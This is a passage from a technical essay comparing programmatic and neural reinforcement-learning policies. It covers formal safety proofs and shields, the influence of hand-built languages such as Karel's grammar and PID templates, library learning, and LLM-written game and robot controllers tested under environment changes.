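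In games and robot control, no published study seems to have given programs and networks the same varied training, with equal inputs and practice, and then tested both outside the range of that training. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares programs and PPO networks on the same 14 procedurally generated games, but their training budgets differed and neither was tested under a shift. A table like the one for CoinRun, with a column for programs and another for larger or altered levels, would show whether programs need fewer training levels, extrapolate further, or both.

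## What does a proof about a policy still guarantee after the environment changes?

A proof about a policy holds in every environment that meets the proof's assumptions, including environments where nobody has run the policy. If a change breaks one of those assumptions, the proof no longer applies, even if the policy still works. Some proofs assume nothing about the environment and still hold after any change to it, but they guarantee much less. Researchers often list verifiability alongside generalization as an advantage of programmatic policies, so it matters which kind of proof they have.

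### What goes into a proof

Verification starts from a fixed policy π, a set of possible starting states S₀, and a model f of the environment, which gives the next state for every state and action. The engineer also needs a property to prove, such as "the pole never falls". A safety property over n steps has this form:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the state sₜ is safe, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

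A test run checks this for only one starting state, while a proof has to cover all of them, and there are infinitely many when positions and speeds vary continuously.

One method writes out all n steps as a single logical formula and asks a solver to find a run that violates the property. Z3, a widely used solver of this kind, either returns such a counterexample or establishes that none exists. The formula contains a copy of the policy for every step, so it can grow too large to solve, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out. The alternative is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once:

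Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

Tools usually can't compute these sets exactly, so they enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. If the boxes stay inside the safe region, the real states do too. If a box extends outside it, the policy may still be safe, because the part outside may contain no real states.

Both methods normally cover a fixed number of steps. A proof for unlimited time needs an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the policy controls it.

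### Properties of the policy and properties of the loop

Suppose x is a machine's deviation from its target, and each step changes it to

x′ = a·x + u

The number a belongs to the environment and u is the policy's action. Let the policy be u = −0.6x, so that x′ = (a − 0.6)x. With a = 1.1, the deviation would grow by 10% per step if nobody intervened, but under this policy it halves. The deviation dies away whenever a − 0.6 lies between −1 and 1, which means for a between −0.4 and 1.6. Here is what happens to a deviation that starts at 1:

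| a | Each step multiplies x by | x after ten steps | Is the action at most 0.6 times the deviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | yes |
| 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.59 | yes |

The last column gives an input-output property, |u| ≤ 0.6|x|. It follows from the policy's formula alone, so it holds for every value of a. Stability is a closed-loop property, meaning it depends on both the policy and the environment, and it fails at a = 1.7. The bound on the action still holds there, but it doesn't stop the deviation from growing.

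A closed-loop proof can allow for some change in advance. If we know only that a lies between 0.9 and 1.3, each step multiplies the deviation by a number between 0.3 and 0.7, so the deviation shrinks by at least 30% per step even if a varies between steps.

Input-output properties are also limited, because they apply to the policy's readings, which can differ from the true state. If a faulty sensor reports twice the true deviation, the policy responds with −1.2 times the true value, which exceeds the bound when measured against the true deviation. At a = 1.1 this error happens to help, shrinking the deviation to a tenth of its size in one step, but the bound doesn't imply this.

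### Proofs about decision trees and racing programs

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a neural network and then a decision tree that imitates it. Like the method behind the first racing programs, VIPER keeps asking the network what it would do in the states that its imitator reaches. It also gives each state s a weight:

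weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the return lost by taking the worst action in that state, so the tree's training emphasizes states where a mistake can lose the most. On Atari Pong, with positions and velocities as input instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for perfect play, compared with 7,967 for standard imitation.

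Bastani and colleagues proved four properties of such trees, each for a different controller:

| Controller | What they proved | Model of the environment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Small changes in the readings don't change the action, at five random states | none | 2.9 s per state |
| Toy Pong against a wall | The player never misses the ball | exact, with a minimum ball speed | under 5 s |
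| Cart-pole | The pole stays up for ten steps | linear approximation | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, other controller | The system settles at its target from anywhere in a small region around it | polynomial approximation | 3.9 s |

Only the first is an input-output property. It was also the only one they could check on the real Atari game, because they had no model of the game's dynamics.

The toy version of Pong shows how closely a closed-loop proof depends on the environment. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavers and can miss the ball. Adding a rule to the tree fixed this, and so did keeping the original tree and lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. Both versions passed verification, so the same tree that can lose with the shorter paddle provably never loses with the longer one. The proof also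 assumes that the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step. It covers 40 steps, long enough for such a ball to cross the 20-unit screen twice, but a ball at half that speed could take 80.

The cart-pole safety proof is weaker than it may sound because it covers only ten steps, which last a fifth of a second in the standard simulator. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to prove safety over longer periods. They trained three new trees by VIPER's method and three by another, and all six earned nearly perfect returns. All six also passed the ten-step check, but the researchers could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof reached only step 27.

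Some of those proofs may be missing because of the verifier's limits, as it sometimes ran out of memory. But König and colleagues found actual runs in which two of the VIPER trees failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 random starts would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure. These trees were newly trained on a slightly different task, so the result doesn't show that the 2018 tree was unsafe.

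In the racing experiments with PROPEL, Verma and colleagues used Z3 to prove a smoothness property of one program in 0.49 seconds. The property limits how abruptly the program's outputs change, which is useful for controlling a car but doesn't guarantee that the car won't crash. Many of PROPEL's programs crashed on unseen tracks.

### A verified program as a guard for a network

A program can also supply the guarantee while a network does most of the driving. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network and then searched for a simple program that behaves similarly and that they could prove safe. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program was a single line:

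action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

To prove such a program safe for unlimited time, their tool looks for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

A run that starts where the polynomial is at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. If the tool can't find a suitable polynomial for all the starting states, it tries fewer of them and later adds another program for the rest. A stricter version of the pendulum task needed three programs, joined by if-statements.

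The states where E is zero or negative form the inductive invariant, and the guard keeps the system inside it. At each step, the guard uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the guard allows the action. Otherwise, the guard substitutes the program's action. Zhu and colleagues call this mechanism a shield, and it works without analyzing the network's weights.

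They tested it on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each. The unguarded network violated the safety condition in eight of the tasks. The guard prevented every violation and added between 2% and 21% to the running time. The guarded network also reached a steady state faster than the program alone on all 15 tasks. On cart-pole, it took 681 steps on average, compared with 1,913 for the program. An engineer can therefore have a proof and keep the network's better performance.

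Zhu and colleagues then changed some of the environments and built a new guard for each, while leaving the network as it was.

| Change | Failures of the unguarded network | Time to build the new guard | Times the guard stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
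| Self-driving: an obstacle to avoid | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The new guards prevented these failures too. Training a network took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a guard took well under half as long as retraining would have. But these times exclude the work of discovering what had changed and updating the model. In the abstract, the researchers claim safety in "unanticipated or previously unobserved environments", but they knew the new mass, length or obstacle before they built each guard. They compared each new guard with an unguarded network, so the results don't show whether the old guard would have failed. After a small change the old invariant may still be valid, so it would make sense to check it against the new model before searching for another.

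Unlike the other three changes, the obstacle alters what counts as safe. The model of the car's motion can remain perfectly accurate, but the old proof no longer guarantees safety because it assumed a road without the obstacle. Zhu and colleagues made a similar change when they reduced the pendulum's permitted swing from 90° to 30°, as a vehicle like a Segway would require. The pendulum's physics stayed the same, but the network broke the new limit 41 times in 1,000 runs. A new guard prevented all 41 violations by overriding 414 of five million decisions.

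Their method can also prepare for some changes in advance. It allows an unknown disturbance in the equations of motion, as long as the disturbance stays within fixed bounds. In their lane-keeping task, the model treats the road's curvature as a disturbance, so one proof covers every road whose curvature stays within the bound. The racing experiments could test only a few unseen tracks, and each result applied only to the track tested. Choosing the bound is difficult. Zhu and colleagues assume they can estimate it accurately during operation by fitting a normal distribution to the disturbances. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so any cut-off leaves some chance of a disturbance that the proof doesn't cover.

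### How large is the programs' advantage?

Bastani and colleagues ran the robustness check for Atari Pong on both their tree and a neural network. For the network, Reluplex, then a leading verification tool, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree took 2.9 seconds per state and gave a more precise answer. The difference is large, but it comes from five states, one network and a tool from 2017, and the check concerns an input-output property.

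Closed-loop properties are harder to verify for trees. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a tree reaches its goal safely when the system has unlimited time. This holds even when the action alone determines how the state changes. With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

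Much of the difficulty in reachability analysis of a tree comes from the thresholds that make it easy to read. Two nearly identical states on either side of a threshold can receive very different actions, so a reachability tool must split its set of states there and follow each piece separately. A tree with ℓ leaves can produce up to ℓᵏ pieces after k decisions, which is more than a billion for two leaves and 30 decisions. A neural network usually gives similar states similar actions, which makes it easier to keep the set in one piece.

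The worst case often doesn't occur, because most pieces never reach most thresholds. Schilling and colleagues verified a 177-node tree that flies a simulated quadcopter through a corridor. Verification took 84 seconds according to their table, but six and a half minutes according to their text. The tree imitates a network that an earlier team had verified by dividing the starting states into 16 groups, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. Verifying the groups one after another would take at least 2 hours and 40 minutes, about 25 times as long as the slower figure for the tree. But the two teams used different tools and worked about four years apart.

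Schilling and colleagues also proved that a five-node tree can balance a pole forever. The proof was possible because the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing. They could not verify a controller for a pole that starts out hanging down. Their analysis includes the time between decisions. A proof that covers only the decision points would miss cases where the system briefly leaves the safe region and returns before the next decision.

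Larger programs are harder to verify. VIPER's decision tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report the tree's return but no proof about its behavior. In König and colleagues' experiments, 40 of 48 attempts to improve and verify cart-pole trees ran out of memory, although the cart-pole state has only four variables.

Neural verification has also advanced since 2018. Schilling and colleagues mention a yearly competition among tools for verifying systems with neural controllers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyzes a neural controller together with its environment. It computes the set of reachable states forward until the set stops growing, and also works backward from unsafe states. Researchers seek the same kind of closed-loop guarantee for trees.

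*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) adapts a method developed for neural policies to ensembles of decision trees. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* rewrites a network as a tree that computes the same function, so any proof about the tree also holds for the network. This isn't true of VIPER's trees, because they only approximate the network.

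A verifier can guide the training of both programmatic and neural policies. König and colleagues fine-tune a tree by starting half of its practice episodes in regions from which their verifier could not prove safety. On a task in which a car must climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree with a complete 200-step proof. Without those starting points, the same procedure succeeded in 46 runs, so much of the gain came from further training and repeated checking. On cart-pole, the average number of steps with a proof rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. For neural policies, König and colleagues cite work from 2022 to 2024 that uses a verifier's counterexamples to repair them.

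I think trees are faster to verify than networks when the controllers are small, but how much faster in 2026 is uncertain. The speed comparisons date from 2018 and 2023 and used older tools to verify the networks. A fair test would run current verifiers on a tree and a network that perform equally well, with the same environment model, starting states and property.

### Monitoring the assumptions

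Because a proof states its assumptions, an engineer can check them while the system runs. Take the earlier policy u = −0.6x, and suppose the engineer assumes that a is 1.1 and that a disturbance d never exceeds 0.1 in size:

x′ = 1.1x + u + d = 0.5x + d

If the deviation is at most 0.2, the next one is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The range from −0.2 to 0.2 is therefore an inductive invariant. After each step, the system can calculate the disturbance as d = x′ − 1.1x − u and raise an alarm if it was larger than 0.1.

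Suppose a changes to 1.7 and no one notices. The monitor registers this as a disturbance of 0.6x. With no other disturbance, a deviation that starts at 0.1 grows by 10% per step. On the seventh step, the apparent disturbance reaches 0.106 and sets off the alarm. The deviation is then 0.195, which is still within the range, but on the eighth step it reaches 0.214 and is outside it.

The alarm always goes off by the step in which the deviation leaves the range, but that may be too late to help. A single jolt of 0.5 would set off the alarm and push the deviation out of the range in the same step. The proof also doesn't provide a safe action to take once the alarm goes off. At a = 1.7, the policy u = −1.2x would halve the deviation at every step, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the new value of a. The guard of Zhu and colleagues has the same weakness, because it uses its model to predict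 the next state. If the model is wrong, the guard may allow a dangerous action, and the program it falls back on may not be safe either.

Unlike a proof, test scores on unseen tracks or larger grids don't come with a list of conditions to monitor. A neural policy with a closed-loop proof would also have such a list, so programs have an advantage in monitoring only to the extent that they are easier to verify.

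## How much of the gain comes from the hand-built language?

A large part of the gain comes from the language, although no experiment has measured the exact share. In Karel, a simple search through programs in the language does at least as well as systems that first learn where to search. In TORCS, an untrained hand-written controller finishes every track. But the neural networks that later matched the programmatic policies also had help from their designers.

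### What the designers decide

A language's designer decides what a policy can sense, what one line of code can do, and which programs the search tries first.

| Choice made before learning | Part of the solution it supplies |
|---|---|
| TORCS: 29 sensors, from up to 89 plus a camera image | Engine speed and position across the track arrive as single numbers |
| TORCS: PID template | The idea of correcting an error in proportion to its size, history and rate of change |
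| TORCS: if-then switch | A way to aim for a lower engine speed when the car is off center |
| Karel: wall tests relative to the robot's heading | A corridor gives the same readings in any direction and in a room of any size |
| Karel: marker tests | The stopping condition in StairClimber and Maze |
| Karel: "while" loops | Movement that continues until a reading changes, over any distance |
| Karel: at most 45 symbols, with limits on nesting and chaining | No room for a long step-by-step route through one maze |
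| Parking: distances to the neighboring cars | Thresholds that still make sense in a tighter space |

The designer can also set the target value of a PID controller. The 2018 racing grammar, as Rajabpour and colleagues present it, uses a predefined constant for this value, whereas PROPEL learns it.

The PID template leaves little for a search to find. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues published for PROPEL reads two sensors and contains six different numbers: a threshold for being near the center line, two target engine speeds (0.45 and 0.39) and three coefficients. The 2018 program reads the same two sensors, its targets each differ from PROPEL's by 0.01, and its two largest coefficients differ by roughly a tenth. The two search methods produced almost the same controller, as one would expect if the template largely determined the result. However, Abhinav Verma and Swarat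 Chaudhuri worked on both projects, so the searches may not have been independent.

A less visible part of Karel's language is the hand-set probability of each grammar rule, which LEAPS used to generate its random training programs. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis list these probabilities in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*. A new statement is a "while" loop 15% of the time and a "repeat" loop 3% of the time. Half of all sensing tests are "frontIsClear", and half of all actions are "move".

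These weights affect generalization. Take the two programs from the earlier example that cross an 8×8 room, of which only the "while" version also crosses a 100×100 room. Walking into a wall does no harm in ordinary Karel, so any repeat count from 7 to 19 works in the small room. The chances of drawing each program are:

```
while frontIsClear: move     0.15 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0068
repeat 7 to 19 times: move   0.03 × 13/20 × 0.2 × 0.5     = 0.0020
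```

The 0.9 is the chance that the test is not negated, and the 0.2 is the chance that a statement is a single action. Training can't distinguish the two programs, but with the hand-set weights, a random draw is about 3.5 times as likely to produce the "while" version, which generalizes, as the "repeat" version. If the options at each step were equally likely, the "repeat" version would be 6.5 times as likely as the "while" version.

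### Short in which language?

The right-hand rule is a short program in Karel's language, which can express it even more briefly than the version given earlier:

```
while not markersPresent:
    turnRight
    while not frontIsClear:
        turnLeft
    move
```

The program makes the robot turn right, then turn left until the way ahead is clear, and take a step. A random draw under the hand-set weights produces this program about once in 220 million tries. The length in bits of a program with probability p is log₂(1/p), so this one is about 28 bits long. The earlier version moves the robot along the same path but is 37 bits long.

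Now suppose the language provides only the robot's coordinates x and y, its heading h (0 for north, 1 for east, 2 for south, 3 for west) and a map of the walls. The program has to work out which square is ahead before it can check it, so "front is clear" becomes:

```
D = [0, 1, 0, -1]
not wall[x + D[h]][y + D[(h + 1) mod 4]]
```

This takes about 18 symbols, where Karel needs one. If each symbol were a free choice among 30, the 17 extra symbols would add 83 bits, about three times the length of the whole Karel program. A grammar would rule out many combinations, so the increase would be smaller, but still large for a search that has to find the expression by trial and error. Without the map, the program can't sense walls. It could store a route for one maze, or try a move and check whether its coordinates changed.

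Other policies are short when written with coordinates but awkward to write in Karel. For example, a policy that stops in the middle of the room has to compare the agent's coordinates with half the room's width and height, and Karel has no arithmetic.

A classic theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in language U. For any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages that can run any program, the invariance theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

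|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that a program in U can begin with an interpreter for V and then run V's shortest program for x. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, and the same argument works with U and V swapped.

A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible when x takes a billion bits to describe, but the programs here are tiny. The theorem guarantees that the shorter of two policies stays shorter in the other language only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. Even if c were just the 83 bits for one sensing test, the lengths would have to differ by more than 166 bits, but the whole right-hand rule is only 28 bits long. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy that is short in one hand-built language will be short in another. Karel's language isn't even universal, and some policies that are short in Python have no Karel program.

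### The same language with a simpler search

LEAPS combines Karel's language with a learned embedding of programs. To find out what the embedding adds, Carvalho and colleagues removed it and ran hill climbing directly on programs. Their search starts from a random program and creates 250 variants, each by deleting a random part and generating a replacement with the hand-set weights. It moves to a better variant if there is one, and otherwise restarts from a new random program. Each run could test up to a million programs, and the researchers averaged the results of 32 runs.

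They compared this with LEAPS and two other methods that use learned embeddings: HPRL, which chains several programs together, and a beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once. The table gives average returns.

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search in an embedding | Hill climbing in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber, Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
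| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing equaled or beat every other method on all ten tasks. (The LEAPS score for Harvester is higher here than the 0.45 that Rajabpour and colleagues list.)

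Carvalho and colleagues found that small random edits to a Karel program preserve its behavior about as well as small moves in LEAPS's embedding, which is trained for that purpose. They also ran the same hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 starting points. For any target return, searching the language was at least as likely to reach it as searching the embedding, and often much more likely. On these tasks, the embedding therefore adds nothing beyond what the language and its hand-set weights already provide.

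That conclusion covers learning, but not generalization to larger rooms, because Carvalho and colleagues did not test larger grids. One of their perfect Harvester programs repeats "move, pick up marker" 14 times before turning, which is enough to cross an 8×8 room but not a 100×100 one. They did repeat the searches in a version of Karel where an invalid action ends the episode. Hill climbing's lead grew, and they suggest that the embedding did worse because LEAPS had learned it from runs in ordinary Karel.

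Karel's language also has limits. In Snake, the robot must repeatedly find a marker that reappears in a new place, but none of the robot's five readings gives the marker's location. Hill climbing scored 0.65 on this task. *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists 0.67 for a neural policy, which reads the whole grid in that paper's set-up.

### A controller that could already drive

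In the racing experiments, Verma and colleagues kept the language fixed and varied PROPEL's starting point. PROPEL normally starts from a simple hand-written PID controller, but they also started it from networks trained by DDPG. The table gives the median lap time on the training track and the share of the 25 seeds in which the car crashed.

| Track | Hand-written controller, untrained | PROPEL started from it | PROPEL started from a network |
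|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 s, 0% | 94 s, 4% | 98 s, 12% |
| E-Road | 323 s, 0% | 119 s, 4% | 108 s, 8% |
| Aalborg | 244 s, 0% | 147 s, 12% | 140 s, 48% |
| Ruudskogen | 340 s, 0% | 125 s, 16% | crash, 68% |
| Alpine-2 | 403 s, 0% | 257 s, 16% | crash, 92% |

On the two easiest tracks, the starting point made little difference. On two harder tracks, Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, success depended on starting from a program that could already finish. Most programs that started from a network crashed there, as often as the DDPG networks did.

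PROPEL's programs failed in 10 of the 20 pairings of a training track with an unseen track, whereas the untrained, hand-written controller they started from finished all five tracks. Training on one track cut the lap time there by 36% to 70%, but it also removed some of the controller's original generality.

The starting program doesn't always contribute this much. On the mountain-car task, the hand-written controller scored 0.59 and PROPEL's program scored 95.63, close to the network's 97.16.

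### Changing the language

Few experiments change the language while keeping the search the same. The closest is Verma and colleagues' comparison of PROPEL's PID programs with its regression trees, which used the same loop for both. On each of the five tracks, most seeds of both kinds learned the track they were trained on. Across the 20 pairings of a training track with an unseen one, the PID programs finished in 10, the trees in five and the networks in two. Replacing the PID language with trees therefore removes five of the eight pairings by which the PID programs led the networks.

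The trees drove faster, which may explain some of that difference, but their lap times on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 were only 5% and 8% shorter. In the eight pairings that start from those two tracks, the PID programs finished five times and the trees twice. This suggests that the PID template helps apart from its effect on speed, although eight pairings are few and lap time only roughly indicates cornering speed. The template also mattered for learning, since the 2018 searches without a sketch failed.

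Lin and colleagues tested the effect of adding building blocks to Karel, using tasks that take thousands of steps. For each task, they searched for three or five useful programs, then trained a network to choose which one to run next. They compared this with a similar network trained to choose among the basic actions, and with running the programs in random order.

| Task | Network choosing basic actions | Network choosing programs | Programs in random order |
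|---|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Farmer | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The larger building blocks raised the network's score on every task, but they were nearly useless without a good way to choose among them. When Lin and colleagues made two of the tasks up to 16 times longer without retraining, the network with these building blocks lost less of its score than LEAPS and HPRL did. However, the search chose the building blocks separately for each task using that task's reward, so they were not general additions to Karel's language.

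### Counting priors on both sides

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a test score is poor evidence of generalization unless we account for the system's priors (the knowledge its developers built in) and its experience (what it saw in training). He uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for handling situations that neither the system nor its developers had encountered.

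By that standard, it is a modest achievement for a Karel program to work on a 100×100 grid. The program had not been run in a room that large, but people had already supplied wall tests and loops that work in a room of any size. Although Karel began as an environment for teaching programming, Trivedi and colleagues designed their tasks for the existing language, so the good fit may come from the choice of tasks.

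Networks have priors too. A convolutional layer, for example, assumes that a local pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

| | Supplied to the programs | Supplied to the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Karel: sensing | Five local readings | The whole grid or the five readings in 2021; the readings in the re-test |
| Karel: memory | Position in the code | An LSTM layer in 2021; the previous action in the re-test |
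| Karel: preference among policies | Rule weights and size limits | Settings chosen from 216 combinations, using the same five tasks |
| TORCS: control | PID templates | No control template |
| TORCS: caution | A slow hand-written start, in PROPEL | A more cautious reward, chosen after earlier networks had crashed |

Performance roughly follows how much prior knowledge a policy is given. Networks did better once researchers gave them local readings and the previous action in Karel, or a more cautious reward in TORCS. The LSTM is an exception, because it had the local readings and still failed on the large maze. The overall pattern suggests that the supplied knowledge matters more than whether the policy is code or a network.

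Bias toward a particular solution is easier to measure in a programming language than in a neural network. One can calculate from Karel's grammar how strongly it favors the right-hand rule, but nobody has a comparable calculation for how strongly gradient descent favors that rule in a particular network.

### Can a system build its own language?

Supporters of programmatic policies can reply that a language is reusable, so the work of designing it is spread over many tasks. Karel provides some support for this argument. Its DoorKey, OneStroke, Seeder and Snake tasks date from 2023, two years after the other six, and hill climbing solved Seeder and came close on OneStroke without any change to the language.

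A system can also extend its language itself, which researchers call library learning. It solves some tasks, looks for code that recurs in the solutions and gives that code a name, so later programs can use it as a single symbol. DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, is the best-known example. In simplified form, such a system looks for the library L that minimizes

size of L + total size of the solutions written with L

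The inner part of the right-hand rule, which turns the robot and moves it one step along the wall, takes 21.5 bits to encode under the hand-set weights. If the system stored it as a new action, followWall, and gave it a one-in-ten chance among actions, each use would take only 5.6 bits. For two tasks that need it, the total would fall from 43 bits to 33, including the bits needed to store the definition. A random draw would then produce "while not markersPresent: followWall" about once in 3,700 tries instead of once in 220 million.

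*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) explains that the same mechanism biases later searches toward whatever worked before. The paper also notes that most existing models evaluate candidate libraries by repeatedly solving all their tasks. This would be slow for a physical robot.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, measured how well learned libraries transfer in robot control. One language model wrote programs for a simulated robot, and another turned the record of these attempts into reusable skills and notes. The researchers combined the skills and notes from ten tasks into one library and tested it on different tasks. The table compares successes with this library and with an empty one. RoboDojo is a benchmark for a two-armed robot.

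| Test tasks | Source of the library | Empty library | Learned library |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Other RoboDojo tasks | 65 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| LIBERO-PRO | RoboDojo | 45 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | 22 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| RoboCasa365 | Other RoboCasa365 tasks | 22 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

The libraries helped on new tasks from the same benchmark, but the gains on a different benchmark were very small and could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues think that the prompt for the second benchmark already covered the general lessons, and that the more specific skills did not address what the robot lacked there.

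The learned skills did not replace the hand-built layer either, since they all call the same fixed functions for perception and movement. The researchers had to align those functions across benchmarks before they could move a library from one to another. They trained no neural policy on the same tasks, so we still don't know whether programs with a learned library transfer better than networks with the same experience.

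## Do programs written by language models remove the hand-built language?

Having a language model write the programs removes the hand-built grammar, but people still decide which inputs the program receives, and they often add helper functions and advice. Other knowledge comes from the language model's training text. In one recent test, Python controllers coped with several changes to a game's physics, but the test included no neural policies. In a fluid-flow experiment that tested both kinds of policy, the program and one neural network stayed stable, while another network did not.

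### Writing, playing and revising

Ahmed and colleagues have a language model rewrite its Python controller after each episode of play. The model always revises the latest version, even when an earlier one scored higher.

In Pong, one revision made most of the difference. An early controller moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and scored −8. The record showed the paddle arriving late, so the model changed the target to

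target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

If the ball is at height 100 and moves 3 pixels per step, the paddle now heads for 115. The model also reduced the tolerance around the target from 8 pixels to 4. The next score was +18 out of a possible 21. Most revisions help less than this. Of 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best controller found so far in the same run.

On all six Atari games, the best programs outscored a PPO network trained for 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO overtook them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still trailed on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. The comparison is rough because each run's score comes from its single best episode, which favors lucky runs. Ahmed and colleagues also don't specify whether PPO received pixels or the same list of objects as the programs.

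The printed Pong controller reads only the ball's height and vertical speed and the height of its own paddle, so it can't depend on the opponent's paddle. PPO did depend on it, which ruined its scores when Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still. Ahmed and colleagues did not test their controller on that variant.

In games with a few buttons, the language model picks its own numerical constants. Robot control needs finer adjustment, so there the researchers split the work. The model writes 14 formulas, φ, such as the body's tilt or a sine wave that marks time, and a random search fits a table of weights, W:

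action = W · φ(observation, time)

The system then clips the result to the permitted range. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints, W has 84 entries. Apart from the clipping, the policy is a single-layer network whose inputs a language model designed.

In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) had a language model write whole controllers, with and without an optimizer that tuned the numbers in each one. Tuning raised the return from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum, and from 34 to 153 for a simulated four-legged robot.

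### Eight changes to Flappy Bird

All three of Ahmed and colleagues' best Flappy Bird controllers survived four of the eight changes without adjustment: stronger gravity, drag, a rise in gravity partway through, and a narrower gap.

The one controller the researchers print helps explain this. Near a pipe, it flaps when the bird sinks below a certain line and otherwise does nothing. The line sits above the lower pipe by a quarter of the gap's height or 20 pixels, whichever is larger. If the gap runs from 200 to 300 pixels below the top of the screen, the line is at 275. If the gap shrinks to 220–280, the line moves to 260. The code checks the bird's speed in four places, but three of the checks have no effect because both outcomes are "do nothing". The controller works much like a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room is too cold without estimating how fast heat escapes.

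Stronger gravity is a fairly mild change for such a rule. If a flap gives the bird an upward speed v and gravity is g, the bird rises by about

h = v² / 2g

before it falls again. Suppose that v is 9 pixels per step, the gap runs from 200 to 300, and the bird flaps at 275. Ignoring the bird's own size, we get:

| Gravity | Rise after a flap | Highest point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27 pixels | 248 | stays in the gap |
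| 1.0 | 41 pixels | 234 | stays in the gap |
| 0.5 | 81 pixels | 194 | hits the upper pipe |

Stronger gravity and drag both shorten each hop, which leaves more room below the upper pipe. So three of the four changes that the controllers survived made one common way of crashing less likely. Weaker gravity or a stronger flap would be a harder test of this rule.

The example also shows how refitting can help. At a gravity of 0.5, reducing the distance between the line and the lower pipe to 10 pixels puts the line at 290, and the bird peaks at 209, inside the gap. In the actual experiment, refitting fully fixed three of the five failures. Each failure must be one controller failing under one change, since only four changes remained after excluding those that all three controllers survived.

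Refitting the program's constants did not restore play when gravity was reversed. Ahmed and colleagues blame the program's structure, which suggests that a flap pushed the bird down in this test. If a flap still pushed the bird up, nothing would bring it down, and no controller could survive. If flaps were indeed reversed too, the controller should flap when the bird is too high, but its rule is to flap when the bird is too low, and new constants don't reverse that comparison.

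They report results under the eight changes only for their own controllers, so we don't know whether a neural network would have survived the same four changes. A network that received the bird's height relative to the gap could have learned much the same rule. A PPO network learned the original game about as well as the program, but took 2 million steps compared with the program's 21,419.

### Heuristic learning

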